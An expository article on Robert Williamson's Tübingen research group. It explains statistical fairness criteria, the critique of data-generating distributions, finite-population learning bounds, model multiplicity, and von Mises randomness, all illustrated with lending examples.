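# Robert Williamson's Tübingen research on fairness and the foundations of machine learning

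## The Tübingen group and the assumptions it examines

Robert C. Williamson is a machine learning theorist from Australia who leads the Foundations of Machine Learning Systems group at the University of Tübingen in Germany. In machine learning, a computer derives a rule for prediction from recorded examples. Williamson and his co-authors examine assumptions that most of the theory takes for granted: that the examples come from a true probability distribution, that statistical independence has one clear meaning, and that good performance on average justifies a prediction about one person. Much of their work concerns fairness, since they think these assumptions fit predictions about people especially badly.

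Williamson trained as an electrical engineer. *Bob Williamson CV May 2020* lists posts at the Australian National University in Canberra from 1990 to 2020, alongside senior posts at NICTA, a national research institute for information technology that he helped to create, and at its successor, Data61. The Australian Academy of Science's profile *Robert Williamson* gives his best-known work as "kernel machines", learning methods that rest on the geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces. He developed three widely used versions of one such method, the support vector machine, and so helped build the standard theory long before he criticised its foundations. His work changed direction late in his Canberra years. A 2018 paper on the cost of fairness in classification won a prize at the main conference on algorithmic fairness, and by 2020 he described his most recent work as theory for ethical machine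 learning.

Williamson moved to Tübingen in April 2021, and his group, Foundations of Machine Learning Systems, dates from that month. According to *Robert Williamson moves to Tübingen*, an announcement by the regional AI research network Cyber Valley, the university set up his professorship in the context of its Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a large, publicly funded research programme. His office address is also at the Cluster, but the group is part of the Department of Computer Science, and only some of its members are affiliated with the Cluster.

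The two also have different aims. The Cluster, which started in 2019, mostly uses machine learning as a tool for other sciences, such as neuroscience and the physics of gravitational waves, though the university counts ethical reflection on the technology among the Cluster's tasks. The German Research Foundation renewed the Cluster's funding for seven years from 2026 (University of Tübingen, *We Made It*, 2025), and the Cluster held its eighth annual conference in July 2026. Williamson is still on the staff list of the Tübingen AI Center, a separate body to which some of the group also belong.

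Three younger researchers wrote many of the relevant papers with Williamson. Rabanus Derr works on the meaning of independence and on ways to evaluate forecasts. Christian Fröhlich works on imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty by a range or set of probabilities, such as a 20% to 30% chance of rain, instead of one number. Benedikt Höltgen, who studied mathematics and philosophy, asks what probabilities are and how people construct them. According to ELLIS Alicante's *Benedikt Höltgen*, he finished his doctorate in 2026 under Williamson and Nuria Oliver, with a thesis on the construction of algorithmic predictions in society. He has since moved to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam.

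The group chose the word "systems" for its name because, it argues, machine learning has effects only as part of a larger system that includes people. For example, a bank may use a model to produce a number predicting whether an applicant will default on a loan, but a study of the model alone would miss most of what matters. One person at the bank decides which facts about applicants to record, another chooses the number above which the bank refuses a loan, and applicants may change their behaviour once they learn what the bank looks at.

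### A lender's prediction problem

The same lender illustrates the concepts of statistical learning. For each past borrower, it has a set of features, written x, such as income and credit history, and a label, written y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. From many such pairs, the lender wants to learn a rule that takes a new applicant's features and returns a score r(x) between 0 and 1, which it will use as the probability of default.

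Even the label involves a decision. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that "default" has no single definition, because borrowers may pay back part of the debt or pay all of it late. In the US Federal Reserve data that the chapter analyses, borrowers counted as performing badly if, within a set period, they fell at least 90 days behind on any account, or acquired a public record item or a new account with a collection agency. A different cut-off would have changed some borrowers' labels.

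To compare rules, the lender needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. A common choice is the squared difference (r − y)². Take ten borrowers with the same features, one of whom defaulted. A score of 0.1 for all ten gives a loss of 0.01 for each of the nine who repaid and 0.81 for the one who did not, so the average loss is 0.09. A score of 0 for everybody gives an average of 0.10, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. The average loss is lowest at 0.1, the frequency of default among the ten. Training usually searches for the rule with the smallest average loss over the whole dataset. With squared loss, this search moves scores towards frequencies and does not identify which borrower will default.

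A lender needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. *Classification* gives the example of a bad loan that costs six times what a good loan earns. If the probability of default is p, a loan earns (1 − p) − 6p on average, measured in units of a good loan's profit, which is positive only when p is below 1/7. The lender would refuse anyone with a score above about 14%, and most of the people refused near that threshold would have repaid.

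The discussion so far covers only borrowers whose loans have ended, but the lender cares about future applicants. The theory connects the two through a data-generating distribution, a fixed but unknown probability distribution P over pairs of features and labels, from which both past and future data are supposed to come. The aim is then a small expected loss, which is the average loss under P. Because P is unknown, the lender cannot compute the expected loss and uses the average loss over past borrowers instead. For squared loss, the best possible score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the "true" probability that someone with features x will default. The capitals X and Y denote the features and label, which vary at random from one applicant to the next.

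The substitution also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every borrower comes from the same P, whether the loan dates from before or after a recession. "Independent" means that one borrower's outcome gives no information about another's. Independence looks doubtful if a town's largest employer closes and forty of its former workers default in the same month. When both parts of the assumption hold, the average loss of a fixed rule on a large enough sample will very probably be close to its expected loss. With some extra work, theorists can extend such guarantees to rules chosen by training.

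A fixed distribution also implies that predictions do not affect outcomes. *Classification* acknowledges that this often fails. For example, a warning that a student may drop out can lead to help that keeps the student enrolled. Conversely, if a lender charges higher interest to applicants with high risk scores, the extra cost may push some of them into default.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that, for predictions about people, there is no true distribution for a model to approximate. This goes further than calling the distribution an idealisation, which researchers already accept and usually defend by saying that every model is one.

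### Three criteria of fairness

The law, or the lender's own principles, may forbid discrimination between certain sensitive groups, for instance by sex or race. Removing the group from the features is not enough, because many harmless-looking features together can reveal it. Researchers have instead proposed dozens of statistical tests of the resulting scores. *Classification* reduces them to essentially three, all of which are statements of statistical independence. Two quantities are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In the notation used here, R is the score, A is the applicant's sensitive group and Y is the true outcome; ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

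- Independence: R ⊥ A. The score is independent of the group. If the lender only sorts applicants into "flagged" and "not flagged", it must flag the same share of each group.
- Separation: R ⊥ A | Y. The score is independent of the group given the true outcome. Among people who will default, the lender must flag the same share of each group, and likewise among people who will repay.
- Sufficiency: Y ⊥ A | R. The outcome is independent of the group given the score. Flagged applicants must default at the same rate in each group, and so must the others.

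The capital letters matter, since Independence is one particular criterion and statistical independence is the concept behind all three.

An invented example shows how they differ. A lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups and gives them all loans, so all the outcomes become known.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Flagged | 35 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
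| Flagged, among those who defaulted | 15 of 20 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Flagged, among those who repaid | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Defaulted, among those flagged | 15 of 35 (43%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Defaulted, among those not flagged | 5 of 65 (8%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |

Separation holds because the error rates are the same in both groups. Independence fails because the lender flags 35% of group 1 and 45% of group 2. Sufficiency also fails, since 43% of those flagged in group 1 default, compared with 67% in group 2. A member of group 1 could fairly complain that the same flag overstates their risk of default.

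Better engineering would not remove the conflict. With these error rates, the share flagged in a group with default rate p is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p, so two groups with different default rates have different shares flagged. The shares could match only if the lender flagged defaulters and repayers equally often, which would make the flag useless. Independence and Sufficiency also conflict. If the lender flagged equal shares of both groups, and if flagged people defaulted at one common rate and unflagged people at another, the two groups would have the same overall default rate, which they do not. *Classification* proves that a yes-or-no classifier cannot satisfy both Separation and Sufficiency when default rates differ and it wrongly flags at least some people. A lender whose applicants differ in this way has to choose among the criteria, and the mathematics does not determine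 which one it should use.

Each criterion has an argument for it and a known weakness. Independence treats all groups as having an equal claim to loans, but a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen borrowers would default more often and give their group a bad record. Separation draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes, but it also treats the recorded outcome as a measure of what people deserve, which is questionable where that outcome reflects past injustice. Sufficiency makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, but ordinary training often comes close to satisfying it anyway, so requiring it may change very little.

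The textbook's credit data show that the choice affects real borrowers. The data are aggregate figures from 2003 on the credit scores, race and later payment of 174,047 people in the United States. With separate thresholds for each group, set purely for profit, the share of good payers who would have received credit was twice as high in the Asian group as in the Black group. With equal acceptance rates, as Independence requires, the share of bad payers who would have received credit was more than three times as high in the Black group as in the Asian group. Whether that is generous or harmful depends on what a failed loan does to the borrower, which cannot be determined from these figures.

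A related notion is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all applicants with a score of 10%, one in ten defaults. A score calibrated within every group satisfies Sufficiency.

All three criteria depend only on how score, group and outcome occur together, so they cannot show whether a gap comes from a loan officer's spite or an unequal labour market. They also rely on statistical independence. In *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, Derr and Williamson (2025) observe that the field treats independence as primitive and unambiguous, and they use the probability theory of Richard von Mises, an early twentieth-century mathematician, to give it a definite meaning.

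### What entitles a lender to believe a score

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and justified belief. In machine learning, its main question is what entitles anyone to believe a prediction learned from data. Philosophers call such an entitlement a warrant.

If a loan applicant has a score of 10%, neither her defaulting nor her repaying would show that the score was wrong. The usual defence is that the rule had a small average loss on many past borrowers, and she comes from the same distribution. That defence relies on nearly every assumption above, and even if they all held, it would concern borrowers as a group. It also does not explain why the lender should act on the score. Höltgen (2026) remarks in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that people generally assume probabilities help with decisions, but that nobody had shown in general terms when they do.

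Where does the applicant's 10% come from if there may be no true distribution to derive it from? What does a lender assume about the world when it says its scores are independent of race or sex? And what, besides good average performance, could justify trusting a prediction about her?

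## Whether data come from a true probability distribution

Höltgen and Williamson argue that a "true" probability changes with the population, period and features somebody has chosen, that learning theory does not need one, and that assuming one hides those choices. If they are right, the applicant's 10% is not an estimate of any true probability. They first posted the argument in 2024 as *Which Distribution Were You Sampled From?*. The current version, revised in April 2026, has a new title and appeared at that year's ACM FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness.

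### Three borrowers with a rare profile

One way to make the true distribution concrete is to identify it with a real population. For example, the population could be every loan made in a country over 20 years. P(Y = 1 | X = x) would then be the share of borrowers with features x who defaulted, and a single lender's records would be a sample of those loans.

Höltgen and Williamson test this idea on a borrower profile with a very high income and otherwise favourable features. Only three borrowers among millions fit it, and two of them happened to default. The "true" probability of default for such people would be 2/3, and a lender who consulted the full table would refuse them loans. A sensible lender wants to learn the general pattern that high earners rarely default, which comes mostly from borrowers with other profiles, rather than the 2/3 figure.

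The 2/3 also depends heavily on which borrowers are in the table. Another borrower with the same profile who repaid would lower it to 1/2, and a table covering 10 years might contain only one of the three. The more features a lender records, the more of its profiles match only a few borrowers.

The population also has to include both past borrowers, who supply the training data, and future borrowers, whose repayment the lender wants to predict. If both defaulters are in the past, the one remaining borrower will repay, so the default rate of 2/3 is a poor guide to that loan. Drawing from real people is sampling without replacement, because someone already in the records does not come up again as a new case, whereas independent draws from a fixed distribution correspond to sampling with replacement.

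Höltgen and Williamson also looked beyond rare profiles, in an experiment on ACS Income, a large benchmark in which models predict people's income bracket from US census data. For each of the four largest states, they trained pairs of models, one on data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017, and tested both on 2018. Accuracy hardly depended on the training period. Yet with tuned models, which combine several hundred decision trees, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two models. Predictions from coarser models differed less but were also less accurate. The differences were greater in smaller states.

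Some of this may be sampling noise, since the second model in each pair had more data. Comparing models trained on different halves of the 2017 data would help separate noise from the effect of the time period. Either way, a person's score depended on how far back the chosen data went, and accuracy gave little reason to prefer one score over another.

Höltgen and Williamson question whether the standard view can be defended by saying that the distribution changes from year to year. They ask why it should not then change every day, or every second, which would leave almost no data from each distribution.

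The choice of features raises an older puzzle, the reference class problem. People usually take someone's risk of lung cancer to be the frequency of the disease among similar people, but that frequency depends on whether "similar" covers age, sex, country, smoking or diet. With enough features, the group shrinks to one person, and the frequency is either 0 or 1.

Höltgen and Williamson also argue against the idea that the true distribution is a law behind all these tables, as the chance of 1/6 seems to lie behind the throws of a die. They draw on the philosopher Michael Strevens's point that probabilities in gambling look objective because they stay the same when people learn more. Extra facts about a roulette wheel rarely help anyone beat the casino, whereas extra facts about a borrower keep changing the estimate. They think quantum physics doesn't support the idea either. Even if the world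 is random at the smallest scale, the resulting chance that a particular coin lands heads would vary with tiny background conditions that nobody can measure, so it is not what everyday probabilities describe.

They also draw a parallel with the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who noticed how steady crime rates were from year to year and explained this with an abstract "average man" who represented the nation. They argue that a true conditional distribution is much the same construct applied to smaller groups.

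These arguments do not quite prove that there are no true probabilities, because a frequency that depends on the choice of population is still a fact about that population. But the phrase "the true probability that this borrower will default" is incomplete until someone specifies the population, the period and the features, which the standard theory does not require.

### Learning theory for a finite population

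Models do learn useful patterns about people. Höltgen and Williamson show that a classical explanation for this still holds without a data-generating distribution, even though such a distribution seems to explain it.

A lender has l + k real borrowers, each with features and a yes-or-no outcome. It draws l of them without replacement as a training set, which leaves k others. It wants each classifier in a class to have an error rate on the training set close to its error rate on the other k borrowers.

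Whether this happens depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, h, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the lender plots income against debt and flags everyone on one side of a straight line. Straight lines can divide three points in a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form a square, for example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The VC dimension of straight-line rules is therefore 3.

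The theorem holds for k ≥ l > 2/ε, where ε is the gap in error rates that the lender will tolerate. Among all possible ways to draw the training set, the share in which at least one classifier's two error rates differ by more than ε is below

9 · (2l)^h / h! · exp(−ε²l/4).

With h = 3, ε = 0.1 and l = 20,000, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. In all but about two in a hundred million draws, every straight-line rule has an error rate on the remaining borrowers within 10 percentage points of its error rate in training. With l = 10,000 the bound is about 167, which is uninformative because a share of draws cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at about 12,300 borrowers.

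The proof introduces an imaginary test set of l borrowers, drawn from the k who remain.

1. If a classifier's training error is more than ε away from its error on the rest, then in over half of the possible test sets its test error is more than ε/2 away from its training error. Bounding the gap between training and test sets is therefore enough, at the cost of a factor of 2.
2. On the 2l borrowers in the two sets together, even an infinite class of classifiers can produce fewer than 1.5 · (2l)^h / h! different patterns of answers.
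3. For any one pattern, the share of ways to split the 2l borrowers into halves whose error rates differ by more than ε/2 is at most 3 · exp(−ε²l/4).

Multiplying the three factors gives the bound. Steps 2 and 3 come from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of learning theory, and Höltgen and Williamson needed to adapt only step 1. As k grows without limit, their result becomes Vapnik's.

The theorem only counts draws and does not use probability. But a lender has just one draw, and to apply the theorem it must believe that this draw is not one of the exceptions. If every draw were equally probable, the probability of getting an exception would equal the share of draws that are exceptions. Höltgen and Williamson regard equal probability as an additional assumption.

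This assumption is doubtful for a lender. The lender's training set contains only the earliest borrowers, all of whom loan officers had accepted. If a recession follows, this training set may be the kind of draw that the theorem treats as rare and does not cover. The lender still has to assume that future cases resemble past ones, but this assumption is about real people, so the lender can check it when their loans end.

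### A large sample that was badly wrong

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues show how atypical a real sample can be in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. One of the surveys they examined recruited Facebook users and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By April 2021, its estimate of the share of US adults with a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. In May, it overestimated that share by 17 percentage points relative to official counts. Another survey, which was designed to be representative and had about 1,000 responses per round, tracked the official counts well.

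The researchers use an exact formula for the error in a survey average:

error = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is 0.5 when half the population has had the vaccine. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between having had the vaccine and having answered the survey. If N is 250 million and n is 250,000, the square root is about 32, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. A random sample of ten people is typically off by about the same amount, and one of 250,000 by 0.1 points.

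Part of the explanation is that the Facebook sample contained too many white adults and people with college degrees. But correcting for such differences may not be enough. A Census Bureau survey adjusted for both race and education, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. The pattern also appeared in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys from 2021. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the one with a median of 2,700.

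The formula uses only real people and whether each of them answered. This supports Höltgen and Williamson's case for finite populations, since they want machine learning to borrow survey research's methods for non-random samples. The formula also shows how much their theorem leaves open, because a sample as misleading as the Facebook one would be extraordinarily rare by the theorem's count of possible draws.

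### Does the idealisation do harm?

Höltgen and Williamson accept that science depends on idealisations, but think that users need to know in what ways a model is wrong to anticipate when it will fail. They also think that the idealisation of a true probability distribution misleads people about what they are doing.

Their clearest example is the Austrian public employment service, which used a statistical model to help allocate places in job training. The service answered critics by claiming that the model's prediction "follows the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If real chances exist, a low average loss suggests that the model has come close to them, and the choices of data, features and loss seem to be only a means of finding them. Otherwise, somebody has to defend those choices directly. The authors make a similar complaint about the supposed trade-off between fairness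 and accuracy, which treats fairness as a departure from an ideal predictor.

Belief in true individual risks may also influence policy. Höltgen and Williamson cite a study of a Wisconsin programme that used machine learning to identify students likely to drop out of high school. The study concluded that reducing the differences between school districts was more promising than identifying individual students within schools.

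The evidence of harm is suggestive but not strong. Officials can overstate their objectivity without using probability theory, and a careful statistician can assume a distribution and still record every choice. Someone who works with finite populations could also hide how they chose the population. The better argument for the proposal is that it makes the population part of the problem from the start, so its omission would be obvious.

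Höltgen and Williamson also limit their claim. They concede that data-generating distributions are a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random number generators. They add that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless in language modelling, although dialects can cause problems. They expect their proposal to matter more for evaluating models than for training them, since engineers mostly choose whichever training methods happen to work.

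### Reconciling two models

Model multiplicity occurs when several models do equally well on average but disagree about individuals. Höltgen and Williamson point to tests on credit default, rearrest and medical data, in which the predictions of models with near-optimal loss commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points for the same person. On the standard view, at most one of the models can be right, and more data or better training should reveal which. If there is no true probability, the models have nothing to converge on, and multiplicity is a basic feature of prediction.

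Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, they prove that two people who agree on the data cannot end up with equally accurate models that disagree substantially about many individuals, unless they refuse to improve their models.

Their method uses disagreements between two models to correct them. Suppose that for 1,000 borrowers model A predicts a default rate of 30% and model B predicts 10%. Although nobody can observe an individual borrower's probability of default, the defaults in a group of this size can be counted. If 120 of the borrowers defaulted, A was 18 points too high and B was 2 points too low. Subtracting 0.18 from A's predictions for the group lowers A's average squared loss there by 0.18², or about 0.03, and leaves the two models only 2 points apart. The procedure then repeats with another large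 group on which they differ. Each correction lowers the loss by at least a minimum amount, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds with models that agree about almost everyone.

On this account, multiplicity arises because engineers choose models from a restricted class, such as small decision trees. The corrected model does not have to belong to that class.

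Roth and colleagues promise agreement but explicitly not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God decided at random, before time began, which days would be wet. No record of the weather could distinguish the two. They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models might still disagree. They can say nothing about Kasey's true probability, but because there are few such people, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them.

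Höltgen and Williamson object that the proof relies on sampling people with replacement from a stable distribution, so it cannot guarantee ever better predictions about people with unique profiles who were not in the training data. The proof also takes the choice of features as given, even though that choice creates the reference class problem.

The first objection is stronger against the hope of approaching true individual probabilities than against the guarantee of agreement, because the correction step needs only the average outcome in a large group, which a finite population also has. Roth and colleagues note that agreement on 99% of a sampling distribution means agreement on 99% of a population only if the sampling represents that population correctly.

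A harder problem is that the procedure requires both sides to accept the same data. In the census experiment, one model used data from 2017 and the other used data from 2014 to 2017. Their makers could reconcile the models on either dataset, but they would first have to agree on which dataset to use, and the procedure offers no way to choose.

The positions have since moved closer. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, separate the problem of finding one person's probability from that of making many predictions at once. They claim that statistical tools can greatly reduce the second problem but concede that such tools cannot solve the first.

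### Frequencies that never settle

Even when a lender has fixed the population and the features, the default rate may not converge as loans accumulate. Strict frequentists define probability as the limit of a relative frequency in an infinite sequence, and von Mises required such a limit in every collective. In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) ask what remains of this definition when the limit does not exist.

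Williamson and his coauthors begin by questioning the usual reason for expecting real frequencies to converge, which is the law of large numbers. The theorem states that the average of independent draws from the same distribution converges with probability 1. This presupposes a probability with which to measure the exceptions, so the theorem cannot explain why real frequencies should converge. Data cannot settle the matter either, because any finite record is compatible with both convergence and divergence.

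A simple sequence shows how convergence can fail. Write a 1, then two 0s, then four 1s, then eight 0s, and keep doubling.

| Block added | Entries so far | Ones so far | Running frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.68 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.33 |

In a sequence of alternating blocks of zeros and ones, where each block is longer than all the earlier ones combined, the running frequency of ones can keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Because it never converges, "the probability of a one" in von Mises's sense does not exist. Fröhlich and colleagues instead use all the values that the frequency keeps returning to, which here range from 1/3 to 2/3. The lowest is the lower probability and the highest is the upper probability. If the frequency does converge,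 the two are equal and the ordinary definition applies.

The upper probability matters in practice to someone who faces the whole sequence. Suppose an insurer pays out 1 euro for every 1 in the sequence and charges a fixed premium of 0.50 euros per entry. At the end of every long block of ones, the insurer is behind by about 0.17 euros per entry, and the total deficit is larger each time. Only a premium of at least 2/3 of a euro, which equals the upper probability, prevents average losses from recurring.

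Fröhlich and colleagues give ranges of probability a frequentist meaning by using them to describe data, whereas most earlier work used them to describe somebody's beliefs. They also prove a converse for cases with finitely many possible outcomes. For any set of probabilities a cautious decision maker might use, there is a sequence whose frequencies lead to the same upper values.

The use of diverging frequencies is in tension with the argument for finite populations. The statistician Philip Dawid points out in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that infinite populations do not exist, and that nobody will ever have the infinite data needed to determine a limit exactly. Fröhlich and colleagues defend divergence as an idealisation of frequencies that stay unstable over long periods, just as convergence is an idealisation of roughly stable ones. That is reasonable, but researchers defend data-generating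 distributions in the same kind of way.

*Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (2023), a shorter version of the work, acknowledges a related gap. No finite part of a sequence determines its limiting behaviour, so the first 63 entries in the table are compatible with any later frequency. The paper argues that to learn from finite data, the theory also needs assumptions about randomness. Von Mises expressed these through selection rules, which are fixed in advance and pick out part of a sequence.

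## Fairness as statistical independence

A selection rule can pick out a sensitive group, just as it can pick out every tenth loan. Derr and Williamson use this to connect fairness with randomness. They start by objecting to how probability theory defines independence.

In the standard theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, two events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A)P(B). Derr and Williamson object that this formula does not give independence a real-world meaning. They consider one throw of a die, where A is rolling a 1 or a 2 and B is rolling a 2 or a 3. On a fair die, A and B each have probability 1/3, and the product is 1/9. Both happen only on a 2, which has probability 1/6, so they are not independent. If the die is instead loaded so that 2 and 3 each come up half the time, then P(A) = 1/2, P(B) = 1 and P(A and B) = 1/2, so the same two events are independent.

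This loading makes B certain, but A and B can also be independent under a milder loading. If 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4 and the other faces each have 1/12, then A and B each have probability 1/2, and a 2 has probability 1/4, the product of the two. A and B consist of the same faces on all three dice, and only the probabilities differ, so what independence means depends on what probability means. Independence is a relation between beliefs if probabilities are somebody's beliefs, or between frequencies if they are frequencies.

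Kolmogorov deliberately left the interpretation of statistical independence open, but Derr and Williamson think a fairness criterion needs one. For example, people debating a hiring algorithm for Kenya's public service would misunderstand each other if each relied on their own intuitions about independence.

### Collectives and selection rules

Von Mises started with data and defined probability from them. His basic object, the collective, is an infinite sequence, here of 0s and 1s, that has two properties relative to a chosen set of selection rules:

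1. The share of 1s among the first n entries settles to a limit p as n grows.
2. In the part of the sequence that any of the selection rules picks out, the share of 1s settles to the same limit p.

The limit p is then the probability of a 1. A selection rule is itself a sequence of 0s and 1s, with infinitely many 1s, and it picks the entries at the positions where it has a 1. Von Mises explained the second property with a gambler who bets only on the coin tosses that a rule picks out and wins no more often than someone who bets on every toss. He also let rules depend on earlier outcomes, as in "bet after three heads in a row". Derr and Williamson instead fix each rule's choices before anyone sees the sequence.

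In this theory, a sequence is independent of a group if the share of 1s within the group equals the share of 1s overall. Kolmogorov's formula follows whenever the group makes up a stable share of the sequence. The share of entries that are both 1 and in the group is the group's share times the frequency of 1s within it, and that frequency is p. The mathematics therefore hardly changes, but people can now approximately check independence by counting.

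Randomness becomes relative, since a sequence is random only with respect to particular selection rules. The i.i.d. assumption is also treated as a definition of randomness, and Derr and Williamson illustrate the difference with a penguin colony in which some birds have flu. Following von Mises, a researcher lists the penguins and writes 1 for each one with flu. The sequence is random with respect to sex if flu is as common among the females as in the whole colony. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each penguin has its own random variable and one penguin's flu gives no information about another's, but the assumption does not address how flu relates to sex.

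Neither kind of randomness guarantees the other. If each penguin's sex and flu status are drawn together from the same distribution, the data can be i.i.d. even though females catch flu twice as often as males. Conversely, a pattern that repeats forever can be random with respect to sex, although anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the next penguin's flu status.

### Four applicants, repeated forever

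Suppose a lender's applicants arrive in an endless cycle of four, and the lender assigns them the predictions 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means a likely default. Group A could be women and group B immigrants.

| Applicant | In A (women) | In B (immigrants) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | 1 |

The frequency of 1s is 1/2 overall, 1/2 among women and 1/2 among immigrants. Derr and Williamson call a sequence fair to a set of sensitive groups if it is independent of each of them, so these predictions are fair to women and to immigrants. But the frequency is 1 among immigrant women, so the lender flags all of them, and checking only the two groups would not reveal this.

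The same definition covers all three standard fairness criteria, depending on the sequence it is applied to. It gives Independence when applied to all predictions, Separation when applied to the predictions for people with a given true outcome, and Sufficiency when applied to the true outcomes of people with a given prediction.

The lender could fix the problem with the overlap by alternating the cycle with its opposite, so that the predictions repeat 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. It would then flag each of the four kinds of applicant half the time. This sequence is fair to A, B, their overlap and every other group defined by sex and immigration status.

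The sequence is still not fair to every possible group. Among everyone the lender flags, the frequency of 1s is 1, compared with 1/2 overall. Any sequence with infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s has the same problem, because the 1s form a group with frequency 1, the 0s form a group with frequency 0, and the overall frequency cannot equal both. Only a sequence that is constant, apart from a finite number of exceptions, is fair to every group.

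Mathematicians know this as an objection to von Mises, who replied that someone must choose the selection rules in advance to suit the problem. Derr and Williamson apply the objection to "perfectly fair" data, which some discussions seem to treat as an ideal that real datasets fall short of. They interpret such data as random with respect to all possible selection rules and conclude that the data either do not exist or are useless because they never vary.

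Their interpretation is extreme. Nobody is asking for fairness to group C, and data can be fair to a definite list of groups, as the cycle of eight shows. But it is hard to say where the list should end. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and the rate in a group of one applicant cannot match an overall rate of 1/2.

### An equivalence that follows from the definitions

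Derr and Williamson's main proposition is that a sequence with a limiting frequency is fair to a set of groups if and only if it is random with respect to them. The proof is immediate, because both properties mean that the frequency in each group equals the overall frequency.

The argument therefore depends entirely on its definitions. Someone who thinks that fairness concerns what people deserve, or how a loan officer treats them, will not accept equal frequencies as a definition of it. Not everyone will want to call an endless repetition of 1, 0, 0, 1 random, either. Derr and Williamson limit their argument to the three independence-based criteria. They accept that fairness and randomness involve more than these definitions capture, and they take the equivalence as a sign of how narrow the criteria are.

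They still conclude from it that choosing a notion of randomness is an ethical choice. Which groups deserve protection is a contested moral question, and if selection rules and sensitive groups play the same role, choosing the rules also means choosing the groups.

Derr and Williamson use this to argue against a single universal definition of randomness. Under the best-known candidate, from the logician Per Martin-Löf, a random sequence is independent of every selection rule a computer program can carry out. If this were the only correct notion of randomness, there would also be only one correct notion of fairness, and a question people have always argued about would have a mathematical answer. But nobody knows what moral significance the computable groups have, or whether groups defined by gender are among them.

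That is a good argument against a universal definition. It is less convincing as a claim about modelling assumptions in general, because an assumption differs from a demand even when both have the same content. A lender who assumes that default is random with respect to sex makes a factual claim, which its records could refute. If a legislator requires flags to be random with respect to sex, unequal default rates would not refute the requirement. The lender's assumption becomes an ethical matter once it affects what the lender does. For example, the lender might cite it as a reason not to record sex, and then nobody could discover that it was false.

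### Ville's objection

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville showed that collectives can be random in von Mises's sense and still behave unlike tosses of a fair coin. For any list of selection rules, even an infinite one, there is a sequence that passes all of them and has a limiting frequency of 1/2, but in which at least half of the entries so far are 1s at every point. With a fair coin, heads would almost certainly make up less than half of the tosses at some point. A gambler who can vary the stakes, as well as choose when to bet, can profit from this difference.

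Derr and Williamson note that betting strategies can replace any set of selection rules, but not vice versa. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) judge in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* that there was no satisfactory mathematical theory of random objects until the 1960s, when one emerged from the theory of computation.

The objection barely weakens the equivalence with fairness, because the three criteria compare frequencies between groups and ignore the order in which people arrive. A sequence that passes the selection rules is therefore fair in the required sense, even if its order is odd.

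The order may matter to the applicants, though. Suppose that whenever n women and n men have applied, the lender has flagged about √n more women than men. The difference is 100 after 10,000 applicants of each sex and 1,000 after a million. The gap in rates shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1 and approaches zero, so the predictions count as fair, even though the number of extra women flagged grows without limit. A real lender has only a finite record and must decide how large a gap to accept. Derr and Williamson leave approximate fairness to future work.

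### When an overlap has no frequency

In the four-applicant example, the overlap of A and B had a definite frequency, but an overlap need not have one. In *Systems of Precision*, Derr and Williamson (2023) study collections of events that all have precise probabilities even though some of their overlaps do not. Limiting frequencies behave this way. If women make up a stable share of applicants, so does everyone else, and if two groups with stable shares have no members in common, their combined share is the sum of the two. But when two groups with stable shares do have members in common, their overlap may not have a stable share.

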